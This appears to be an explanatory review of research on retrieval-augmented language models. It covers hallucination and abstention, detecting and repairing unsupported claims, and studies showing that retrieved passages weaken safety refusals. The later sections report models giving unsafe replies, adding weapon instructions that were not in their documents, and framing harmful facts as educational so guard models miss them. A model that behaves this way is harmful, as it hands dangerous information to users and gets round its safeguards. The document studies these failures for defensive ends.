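*H* is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's posts *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) report 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

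A model can know a lot and still have a high hallucination rate. The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus knew more but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Conversely, Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the previous version of the test, at 1%.

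The tendency to guess can change quickly between versions of a model. On that earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). *H* can also differ between models that know the same amount. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test without documents, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and Llama on 30.0%, because Llama abstained far more often.

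None of this measures behaviour with retrieved documents. Documents made the 2024 models abstain less, so a model that rarely guesses in this test could still guess when the prompt contains two guarantee periods that almost fit the question.

### Choosing when to answer

Joren and colleagues propose leaving the model as it is and adding a separate decision about whether to show its answer. The decision uses two signals. One, *s*, is 1 if a smaller model labels the documents sufficient and 0 if not. The other, *p*, is the answering model's own estimate of the probability that it is right. Logistic regression, a standard way of turning several signals into one probability, combines them:

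*P*(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*p*))

The researchers fit the three constants *w* on questions with known answers. The operator then sets a threshold, and the system abstains when the estimated risk is above it.

A hypothetical set of 100 customer questions shows what the threshold does. When the documents contain enough information, the assistant would answer 48 of 50 questions correctly if the model is confident and 15 of 20 if it is unsure. When they don't, it would get 7 of 15 right if confident and 3 of 15 if unsure. The operator can let the assistant answer only the safest group, or add the others one at a time. The last two columns show scores that award one point for a correct answer and none for an abstention. A wrong answer loses one point in one column and four in the other.

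| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Score, wrong costs 1 | Score, wrong costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 2 | 96% | 46 | 40 |
| 70 | 63 | 7 | 90% | 56 | 35 |
| 85 | 70 | 15 | 82% | 55 | 10 |
| 100 | 73 | 27 | 73% | 46 | −35 |

Answering everything produces the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. The best threshold depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the chance of being right is *q*, answering gains *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* on average, which is positive only when

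*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, as in AA-Omniscience, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses four times as many, the chance has to be above 80%. Giving a customer the wrong guarantee period may lead to a repair or a dispute for the company, while abstaining leads to a phone call, so the company would probably want the stricter threshold.

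In Joren and colleagues' experiments, the combined method made Gemini, GPT and Gemma models correct 2% to 10% more often when they answered. For Gemma on Musique, however, adding the sufficiency label was no better than using the model's own confidence alone.

Training the model itself to abstain worked badly. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient documents. On Musique, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Apparently the 1,600 examples with ordinary answers influenced the model more than the 400 meant to teach it to abstain. The test covered only one small model, and the training run was unstable, so a different training method might work better.

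### When documents and memory disagree

A document's answer can also contradict what the model learned in training. Often the model should follow the document, as it should for the company's current guarantee terms. But it should not follow a document that is obsolete, mistaken or planted by an attacker, and the text of a passage may not show whether any of these is the case.

According to Setiawan, earlier experiments differed on whether models favour their memory or a document that contradicts it. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in documents and found that models tended to rely on memory. In 2024, Xie and colleagues showed that this happened because the substitutions were crude, and that models readily followed a contradicting document if it was coherent and convincing.

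Setiawan tested whether models would abstain when a passage gave a false answer. He took a passage that answered a question, replaced the answer with a false one of the same type, and placed the passage among four others that did not contain the answer. In one example, he changed the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to the actress Anne Archer. The substitution worked cleanly for 532 questions. Models that had answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing answered 41.6% of these, under the same instruction to abstain. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false answer and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the evidence before answering made little difference.

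This may not be a failure of the models. Their instructions were to answer from the context if it contained enough information, and an altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that names Anne Archer has therefore followed its instructions. The abstentions on the other 58.4% also don't prove that the models detected the error. All five passages in the supportive condition contained the answer, but only one did in the misleading condition, so some models may have abstained because they had little evidence.

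Setiawan also tried comparing the document with the model's memory. The system prompted the model with the question a second time, without the passages, and abstained if the model gave a different answer and rated its confidence at 50 or more out of 100. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, since small models' memories are often wrong. A second version used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer. It kept more of the correct answers but failed when the model's memory and the false passage contained the same error.

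Either check would help the appliance company very little. The model has not learned the guarantee terms, so without passages it should abstain or report low confidence, and both checks then accept the answer based on the documents. They would therefore accept an answer based on an outdated guarantee page. As with overruled court decisions, catching this error requires a record of which page replaced which.

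## Finding and repairing unsupported claims

Abstaining withholds the whole answer, although often only one sentence in it is wrong. A system can instead check the finished answer against the documents and change only the parts they don't support. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, Leiden University, August 2026) compares three ways of making that change.

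### RAGTruth

The study needed answers whose faults people had already marked, and *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contained 17,790 of them. Six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages for each, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars using listing data and customer reviews. Two annotators read each answer independently and marked every part that the source contradicted or did not mention. One answer gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the source gave 24 to 30.

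The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a fault, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were at fault. They found at least one fault in 43.1% of the answers. They also counted claims that might well be true but that the source did not mention, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. The models are too old for the 43.1% figure to be a good estimate for current ones, but the human labels are still useful for testing detectors.

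### From a flagged answer to a repaired one

The Leiden system begins with a detector, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that the researchers fine-tuned on part of RAGTruth. The detector checks each answer against its source for unsupported claims, and only the answers it flags go on to repair.

A program with fixed rules then splits each flagged answer into claims. One answer, a news summary, contained the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date. Ideally the program would have split this sentence into two claims, but it kept it as one.

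Next, a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, acts as the verifier. It receives the source and one claim and has to answer whether the source supports the claim. The system reads the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "Yes" and "No" and computes a support score:

*s* = *P*(Yes) / (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score does not measure how much of the claim has support. The sentence about the arrest scored 0.00, although half of it was correct. Claims that score at least 0.50 stay as they are. The researchers tried three treatments for the rest:

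- Deletion removes the claim. The reader loses the invented date and also the prison term.
- Replacement looks for the fragment of the source that shares the most words with the claim. Here it produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
- Rewriting asks a smaller Qwen model to correct the claim. It produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Before accepting new text, the system checks it for numbers, dates and names that are absent from the source, and the verifier scores the text again. If a rewrite fails, the system tries replacing the claim with source text, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim. Of the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.50, the rewriting version of the system rewrote 913, replaced 459 and deleted the other 1,642.

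Passing these checks does not guarantee a sensible edit. In one restaurant description, replacement swapped a claim about the classy ambiance for a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The complaint was in the source, so the edit passed the verifier.

### How many faults the system finds

The researchers tested the detector on 2,700 answers, of which the annotators had marked 943 as faulty. It flagged 916 answers, and 740 of those were among the 943. Two measures describe this result. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags:

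precision = 740 / 916 = 80.8%

recall = 740 / 943 = 78.5%

The detector's precision was about 80%, meaning that about four in five of its warnings were correct. Of the 1,784 answers without a warning, 203 (11%) were still faulty, compared with 35% of all the answers before the check, and the repair stage never touched those 203. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers trained the detector five times with different random seeds and used the best run. Three of the other runs scored a little lower and one failed.

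Recall and precision were less balanced for single claims. The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims in the flagged answers to the annotators' marks, and 1,206 of these contained marked text. The verifier flagged 2,584 claims, of which 1,035 contained marked text, so its recall was 0.86 and its precision 0.40. A claim that it did not flag was probably fine, since only 4% of those contained marked text.

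The verifier ranks claims better than these numbers suggest. Given one marked and one unmarked claim at random, it assigns the lower score to the marked one 88% of the time. But unmarked claims are almost five times as common, so although the verifier flagged just 27% of them, these incorrect flags outnumbered the correct ones. Moving the threshold helps only a little. At 0.10, precision rises to 0.46 and recall falls to 0.79.

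False alarms lead to unnecessary edits. The detector flagged 176 answers that the annotators considered clean, and the system edited 83.5% of them. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited.

Some of these edits may have been justified, because the annotators missed some unsupported claims. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model recheck RAGTruth's test answers, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 cases where it disagreed with the original labels. They found unsupported text in 676 answers originally labelled clean, more than a third of all such answers. In one case, the source listed 100 ill people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave 100 passengers and 5 crew. The reviewers also developed a detector that they then tested on the new labels, so an independent team might have been less strict. Still, errors like the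 passenger count are real, and the verifier's true precision is probably higher than 0.40, though the Leiden data cannot show by how much.

### Three repairs and three judges

To measure the effect of the repairs, Mulakkayala and colleagues had three judge models check every version of the 916 flagged answers. The table shows the share of answers in which each judge found at least one unsupported passage, and how much of the original text remained.

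| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

Deletion lowered the share by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Rewriting lowered it by 28, 21 and 1.5 points, respectively. The methods ranked in the same order under all three judges, although the difference between replacement and rewriting was not statistically significant with Llama. Qwen's large reductions are somewhat suspect because Qwen was also the verifier, so it was partly checking its own decisions.

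The judges disagreed on the level because some are much stricter than others. Gemma found unsupported text in 97.7% of the 176 clean answers before any repair, Llama in 78.4% and Qwen in 74.4%. A judge that objects to nearly everything has little room to register an improvement. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

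Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected from chance. Two judges who each flag 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. Kappa for pairs of the Leiden judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Judges disagree partly because the question they are given leaves room for interpretation. The instructions for GPT-6 Astra in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) require the evidence to support every "materially important" part of a claim, and judges can differ over what is material. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same news summaries and the same short definition of a hallucination, and Gemini flagged considerably more of the summaries. The paper attributes some of the conflicts to different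 ideas of what a hallucination is.

The agreement on the order has a simpler explanation, which also makes it less impressive. Longer answers give a judge more chances to object, just as they gave the legal tools more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags each claim with probability *f*, independently of the others, it will flag a fully supported answer of *n* claims with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A lenient and a strict judge would then give these results:

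| Claims in the answer | *f* = 5% | *f* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 37% | 99% |
| 7 | 30% | 97% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% |

Both imaginary judges rate the shorter answers as better, although no answer contains a fault. The strict one also shows a smaller improvement, as Gemma did. Answers in the experiment averaged 8.7 claims before repair, 6.9 after rewriting and 5.4 after deletion. Some of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if the system had deleted claims at random, which the experiment did not test. Mulakkayala and colleagues themselves warn that a system can score arbitrarily well on such a measure by deleting more. The human labels are better evidence that the system removes the right claims, since the verifier caught 86% of the claims that contained marked text.

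*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) relies on differences and rankings rather than absolute scores because a different judge agreed only modestly with its main judge, with a kappa of 0.35.

### Choosing a repair

The results do not show which method a company should use. Keeping 80% of the text helps only if that text is useful, and the measure also counts the misplaced complaint about the menu as text kept. Nobody rated the repaired answers for completeness or readability. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that tests of revision report both how many claims gained support and whether the original's supported content survived.

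The order may not hold elsewhere, either. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested repairs on research briefs written by a small model. Removing weak citations, revising the text and attaching different sources all made the briefs more faithful by similar amounts. But each repair also left the briefs with fewer citations, and none scored better than the unrepaired draft on a measure combining coverage and trustworthiness.

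Another option is to discard a faulty draft and use a different one. Niu and colleagues took answers from two small models to each of 450 prompts and used a detector to choose between them. Choosing at random gave a faulty answer 52.4% of the time. Choosing an answer in which the detector found nothing wrong reduced this to 19.3%. Humans labeled the faults, so these rates do not depend on a judge's strictness. However, only 328 of the prompts had an answer that passed, and those were probably the easier ones. The method requires generating two answers, but it avoids the awkward sentences that editing can produce.

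### Other detectors

Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, also works claim by claim, but it checks each claim twice. It first compares the claim with overlapping 25-sentence blocks of the source, because a model can overlook a small contradiction in a long text. Then it checks the claim against the whole source, in case the evidence is spread over several blocks. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. For a contradicted claim, it also returns the conflicting sentences so that a person can check the decision quickly.

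With GPT-4o mini, RT4CHART reached a precision of 78.1% and a recall of 92.0% for whole answers, at a cost of about one cent per answer. These figures use the stricter new labels, so they are not directly comparable with those from Leiden. The choice of model again affected the results, with GLM-4.7 raising recall to 99.2% but lowering precision to 66.3%.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a cheaper approach that does not ask a model for a verdict. A model computes how probable each sentence of the answer is with the documents *D* in the prompt and again without them. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the score is the average difference:

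gap = (1/*n*) Σ [log *p*(*y*ₜ | *D*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)]

A sentence that depends on the documents becomes much less probable without them, while the probability of an invented sentence changes less. On RAGTruth, a score based on this drop ranked an unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a supported one 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 85% for a judge model. The version that used the least computation scored 72% and needed about one forty-seventh as much as the judge. That could be enough to decide which sentences a person should check first. The method works badly for short factual answers, because a model that has learned the fact gives the sentence a high probability with or without the documents.

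Training a detector specially for the task still helps. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 2 billion weights to quote the unsupported words directly. Its F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 81.8% for whole answers on RAGTruth's original labels, compared with 79.6% for the Leiden detector. When the new detector had to find the exact words, its F1 fell to 57.4%. Detecting that an answer contains a fault is thus considerably easier than locating the fault, which is necessary for repair.

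### Faults that a check against the source misses

All of these methods treat the retrieved documents as correct, so none of them would catch an answer based on last year's guarantee page. Repair can even introduce the error by replacing a model's correct "three years" with the outdated "two years" from that page.

The checks also start from the claims in the answer, so they cannot detect a missing fact. If the guarantee covers only household use and the answer leaves this out, a café owner may rely on a guarantee that does not apply, even though the source supports every sentence. A restaurant description could similarly mislead by repeating only the two friendly reviews out of ten, without making any unsupported claim. The checks can in principle detect changes in certainty, but Yu and colleagues found that their detector sometimes accepted a firm statement when the source was only tentative.

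Deletion can create such omissions. Suppose the draft answer to the café owner includes the guarantee's three-year length and, in the next sentence, its restriction to household use. If the verifier scores the sentence about household use 0.4, the system removes it, and the remaining answer is misleading even though the source fully supports it. Such mistakes would not be rare at a precision of 0.40.

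## Harmful questions answered with Wikipedia passages

Checking an answer against its source does not catch a well-supported answer to a question the model should have refused. Retrieval can also change whether the model refuses. In April 2025, An and colleagues found that most models became less safe when given a reputable document collection, even though the prompt tied them to texts that contained little dangerous material.

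### Eleven models with and without passages

The researchers took 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests, in 16 categories ranging from violence and malicious software to political campaigning and personal financial advice. BM25, the word-counting retriever from the legal tests, searched about 20 million passages of English Wikipedia and returned the five highest-ranked for each question.

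Each model answered every question from its own knowledge, and again with an instruction to use only the passages. A third prompt allowed both sources and gave nearly the same results as the passages-only prompt. Llama Guard 2, a guard model, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

The table shows the share of unsafe replies. An and colleagues counted a set of five passages as unsafe if at least one contained a harmful answer to the question. The "all passages" column is the average of the two columns to its right, weighted by how often each kind of set occurred.

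| Model | No passages | All passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
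| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Eight of the eleven models became clearly less safe. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the categories with unsafe replies increased from seven to all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 1%. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without its safety training, answered so many harmful questions without the passages that adding them made little difference. All eleven models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

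The labels are also uncertain. A second judge model agreed with Llama Guard 2 on 85% of replies, and An and colleagues noticed that Llama Guard 2 often raised false alarms on documents. A reply that summarises an encyclopedia passage resembles a document, so the judge may have flagged too many replies in the retrieval condition. Whether some categories count as unsafe also depends on the product. The researchers acknowledge that a legal question may be acceptable in a system built on statutes.

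However, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) also found a rise in unsafe replies in *SafeSearch*, a similar experiment with another judge. They gave four other models 919 harmful questions from one of the collections An's team had used, with three Wikipedia passages for each question. Unsafe replies rose from 16.2% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 10.5% to 21.7% for the larger Qwen-2.5-14B and from 5.9% to 9.9% for a Mistral model.

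### Where the unsafe replies came from

The obvious suspect is Wikipedia itself, which has detailed articles on subjects such as historic computer viruses. But only 5.3% of the passage sets were unsafe, and the other 94.7% contained no harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate follows from the two conditional rates:

*P*(unsafe reply) = 0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315 = 0.0748 + 0.0167 ≈ 0.092

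The share of unsafe replies that came from safe passages is the first term divided by the sum:

0.0748 / (0.0748 + 0.0167) ≈ 82%

About 5,296 questions had safe passages, and some 418 of them got unsafe replies. The other 296 had unsafe passages, and 93 of them got unsafe replies. Questions with unsafe passages were four times as likely to get an unsafe reply, but questions with safe passages were 18 times as common.

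Removing every unsafe passage would therefore reduce unsafe replies only slightly. If Llama-3-8B then answered the affected questions unsafely as often as it did the rest, its rate of unsafe replies would fall from 9.2% to 7.9%. Zhan and colleagues tried such a filter on a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that they had trained to search, and its rate fell from 32.4% to 31.7%.

The 94.7% may be somewhat too high. A passage counted as unsafe only if two models both labeled it unsafe, and the researchers then reviewed the flagged passages and removed false alarms. Nobody systematically checked the unflagged passages for harmful answers that both models had missed.

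### Why harmless passages might weaken refusal

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies the model gave when the passages were safe, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed harmless facts, as when it turned a passage explaining why people deny climate change, and how to respond to them, into material for a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases, despite being told to use only the passages, it added harmful information of its own that it had withheld when answering without them.

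The researchers suspect that the model stopped refusing because of the task it was given. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, whereas the retrieval task is to extract and combine information from sources. Relevant passages may also make a topic look acceptable, and once the model starts answering, it may draw on what it learned in training as well as the passages to give a helpful reply. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that instructions to search, fetch and summarise direct the model towards completing a task and away from judging whether it should.

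Another possible explanation is that safety training works best on short prompts and less well as they get longer. In An's experiment, a single passage changed the models' behaviour, and further passages tended to make it worse. Yu and colleagues also found that one document caused most of the drop in refusals. Letting a small Llama model search four times and read ten documents each time lowered refusals only slightly further, and better search results did not make the model less safe. Yu and colleagues concluded that the effect is largely independent of what the documents contain.

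That conclusion implies that the choice of documents for a product has little influence on its safety. But neither experiment included documents unrelated to the harmful question, so the results can't separate the effect of having any text in the prompt from the effect of having text on the same subject.

### Gemma's apparent safety

Gemma-7B was the only model that gave fewer unsafe replies with passages than without them. To find out why, An and colleagues gave all eleven models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, usually because it wrongly treated the passages as irrelevant. The other models answered 64% to 78% correctly, and none declined more than 4.7%.

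A refusal rate of 22% would not by itself explain Gemma's unsafe rate of 2.9%. If Llama-3-8B had declined a random 22% of the harmful questions it answered, its unsafe rate would still have been about 7%. But most of the harmful questions came with passages that did not contain an answer, and a model that misses answers when they are present will probably decline even more often when there are none. A later version of Gemma that was better at finding answers in passages could lose this protection without any change to its safety training.

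### Four kinds of context

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed their benchmark, published in September 2026, to vary one thing at a time. They had a Claude model look for Wikipedia articles with information that someone could misuse, and write questions that each article would help to answer. The test used 346 of these questions, spread over 20 types of harm, including violent crime, fraud, weapons and self-harm. Each of five open models answered every question in four conditions:

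- with no documents;
- with the article that contained at least part of the answer;
- with articles, usually three, on a related subject that did not contain the answer;
- with randomly chosen articles, again usually three, on harmless subjects such as birds.

Three guard models labelled the replies, and a reply counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. All five models gave the most unsafe replies when they had the answer in the prompt and the fewest with random articles. With related articles, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were roughly as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe but still gave few unsafe replies, while Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more than it did without documents.

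The researchers also measured accuracy, meaning how often a reply conveyed the specific harmful information the question asked for. The accuracy figures are higher than those from the guard models, partly because some accurate replies were historical descriptions and others avoided being flagged by presenting the information as educational.

| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | Related articles | Random articles |
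|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Qwen's accuracy was only 1.4 points higher with related articles than without documents, a difference of about five questions. Most of its rise in unsafe replies must therefore have come from harmful information other than the expected answer. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With related articles, its reply stated that they did not contain the answer, then gave instructions that did not come from them. With random articles, its reply stated only that the answer was missing.

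The results suggest that prompt length does not explain the unsafe answers. Adding random articles made the prompt longer, but it made every model safer. The most dangerous condition had only one article, while the related and random conditions usually had three.

### Unwilling or unable

When a model declines a harmful question because it lacks information, it can appear to be declining because the question is harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had another judge model sort the refusals by the reason given. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with related articles and more common still with random ones. For example, Phi-4 declined one violent question as harmful when it had no documents, but when it had articles about gardening, it declined the same question because the articles did not cover the subject.

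Both replies count as safe, but the second offers little protection if a later search finds the right article. Ministral's replies conveyed the harmful information 0.9% of the time with random articles and 90.7% of the time with the right article, so almost all of its apparent caution was an inability to answer.

Comparing accuracy on harmful and harmless questions shows roughly how unwilling the models remain to answer harmful ones. When the answer was in the prompt, Phi-4 answered 92% of harmless questions correctly but only 41% of harmful ones. Llama scored 88% and 41%. Since both models can read documents well, refusal probably accounts for much of the difference. Ministral had no such gap, with 84% on harmless questions and 91% on harmful ones. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty and scoring, so only large gaps are informative.

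The appliance company's assistant would probably decline many harmful questions because most have nothing to do with dishwashers, so the retrieved pages would be irrelevant. A safety test on that collection would look reassuring, which could mislead the company. If somebody later added repair manuals that explain how to disable safety locks, the assistant might start to answer questions it had previously declined, even though the model had not changed.

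### Which claims survive

An's main claim, that safety measured without retrieval does not carry over to a system with retrieval, has held up well. Even Llama and Phi-4, the two safest models in the later test, conveyed harmful information far more often when an article supplied it. The claim that safe documents can lead to unsafe replies also holds, but only for some models. The explanation based on the model's own knowledge fits Qwen's behaviour.

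An's team also predicted that the safest model without retrieval would be the safest with it. This held for Phi-4 and Llama, but Qwen was third safest without documents and the least safe of the five with either the answer or related articles. The results contradict Yu's claim that the content of the documents hardly matters, since the difference between the right article and random ones was very large for every model.

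Safe passages made Llama-3-8B less safe in An's experiment, but related articles did not do this to Llama-3.1-8B in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's later one. The two experiments used different models, judges and questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for particular facts and left out requests to compose harmful content, such as propaganda. A model can write a misleading speech from almost any passage on the subject, but it cannot find a specific fact in articles that don't contain it. Their benchmark may therefore miss much of the repurposing that An's team observed.

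Results with web pages support the idea that relevance matters. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had eight open models fetch a page and then respond to a harmful request based on it. A judge model scored the replies from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an unrelated page, and 2.25 with a page that warned or argued against the harmful behaviour.

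The harmful details were often missing from these pages, so the models must have supplied them. When the researchers masked subject-specific words but kept the warnings, the models went back to refusing. The effect again varied by model. Five of the eight showed a statistically reliable increase with warning pages, including three Qwen models, while Gemma-3-12B showed none. Among commercial models, the increase was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and 0.4 to 0.6 for two Gemini Flash models.

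There is less evidence on newer models. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models inside software that gives them scientific tools. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct harmful requests on its own, 20% in one chemistry system and 24% in a biomedical one, counting a request if any of three attempts succeeded. A third system, STELLA, caused no increase. These systems add tools and instructions as well as documents, so the rise cannot be attributed to retrieval alone. The results still show that some software can weaken the refusals of a fairly recent model.

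### Prompting and training against the effect

The easiest remedy to apply is a reminder in the prompt. Yu and colleagues told models to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. Across five models and two sets of harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 90% without retrieval to 71% with Wikipedia, and the reminder raised it to 79%. On one of the sets, however, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate with Wikipedia fell from 85% to 76% when the researchers added the reminder.

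In the web experiment, Nawal and colleagues also tested having the model fetch the page in response to a harmless instruction before it saw the harmful request. The average score had risen from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with one, and the new order lowered it to 2.44, removing about a quarter of the increase. The researchers suggest that a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse it. Among six commercial models, the change reduced harm in five and increased it in DeepSeek-V3.

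Training has produced larger improvements, mostly in search agents, which are models that write their own queries and search repeatedly. Zhan and colleagues' SafeSearch uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of ordinary and harmful questions. For a harmful question, an unsafe final reply scores −1.5 and a safe one scores 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. Each search query also receives a small reward if safe and a larger penalty if unsafe. With this training, Qwen-2.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 2.2% of the 919 harmful questions, compared with 32.4% after training on ordinary questions alone, and its accuracy on ordinary questions did not suffer.

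Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, correct individual steps. They look for the points at which an agent's search begins to go wrong, and pair the risky action *y*₋ with a safer one *y*₊ from the same point *s*. Training then minimises the average of

−log σ( *β* [ log (π(*y*₊|*s*) / π₀(*y*₊|*s*)) − log (π(*y*₋|*s*) / π₀(*y*₋|*s*)) ] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, *β* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safer action becomes more probable and the risky one less probable, both relative to the reference model. This is direct preference optimization applied to single steps instead of whole replies.

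The researchers compared several methods on 919 harmful questions from the same collection, with these shares of unsafe replies:

| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 24.7% | 10.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 47.6% | 31.9% |
| Search agent | 37.3% | 16.4% |
| Search agent, unsafe queries blocked | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Search agent, unsafe documents removed | 34.1% | 15.5% |
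| SafeSearch training | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| COMPASS training | 14.1% | 7.6% |

After COMPASS training, both models were safer as search agents than the original models were without retrieval, and they answered more ordinary questions correctly than the untrained agents. On a second set of harmful questions, the trained Llama agent gave unsafe replies to 5.8% of the questions, slightly more than the original model's 4.8% without retrieval.

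The figures for SafeSearch show how much such results depend on who measures them. Zhan's team reported 2.2% for Qwen, but Shen and colleagues measured 18.7%, and for Llama they found SafeSearch worse than no safety training. The teams used different judges, whose scores for the original Qwen model also differed (16.2% and 24.7%). That gap is too small to explain the whole difference, so the training or the set-up probably differed as well. Each team found its own method effective, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

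Part of the improvement also comes from searching less. After SafeSearch training, Qwen ran searches on 22% of the 919 harmful questions, down from 73% after training on ordinary questions alone. Software that retrieves documents for every question, like the appliance company's, would not get this benefit, because the passages are already in the prompt when the model receives the question.

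## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an unusually detailed account of how to build a guardrail. The researchers trained two additional language models to recognise questions and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the chatbot's input and the other checks its output.

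### Kinds of guardrail

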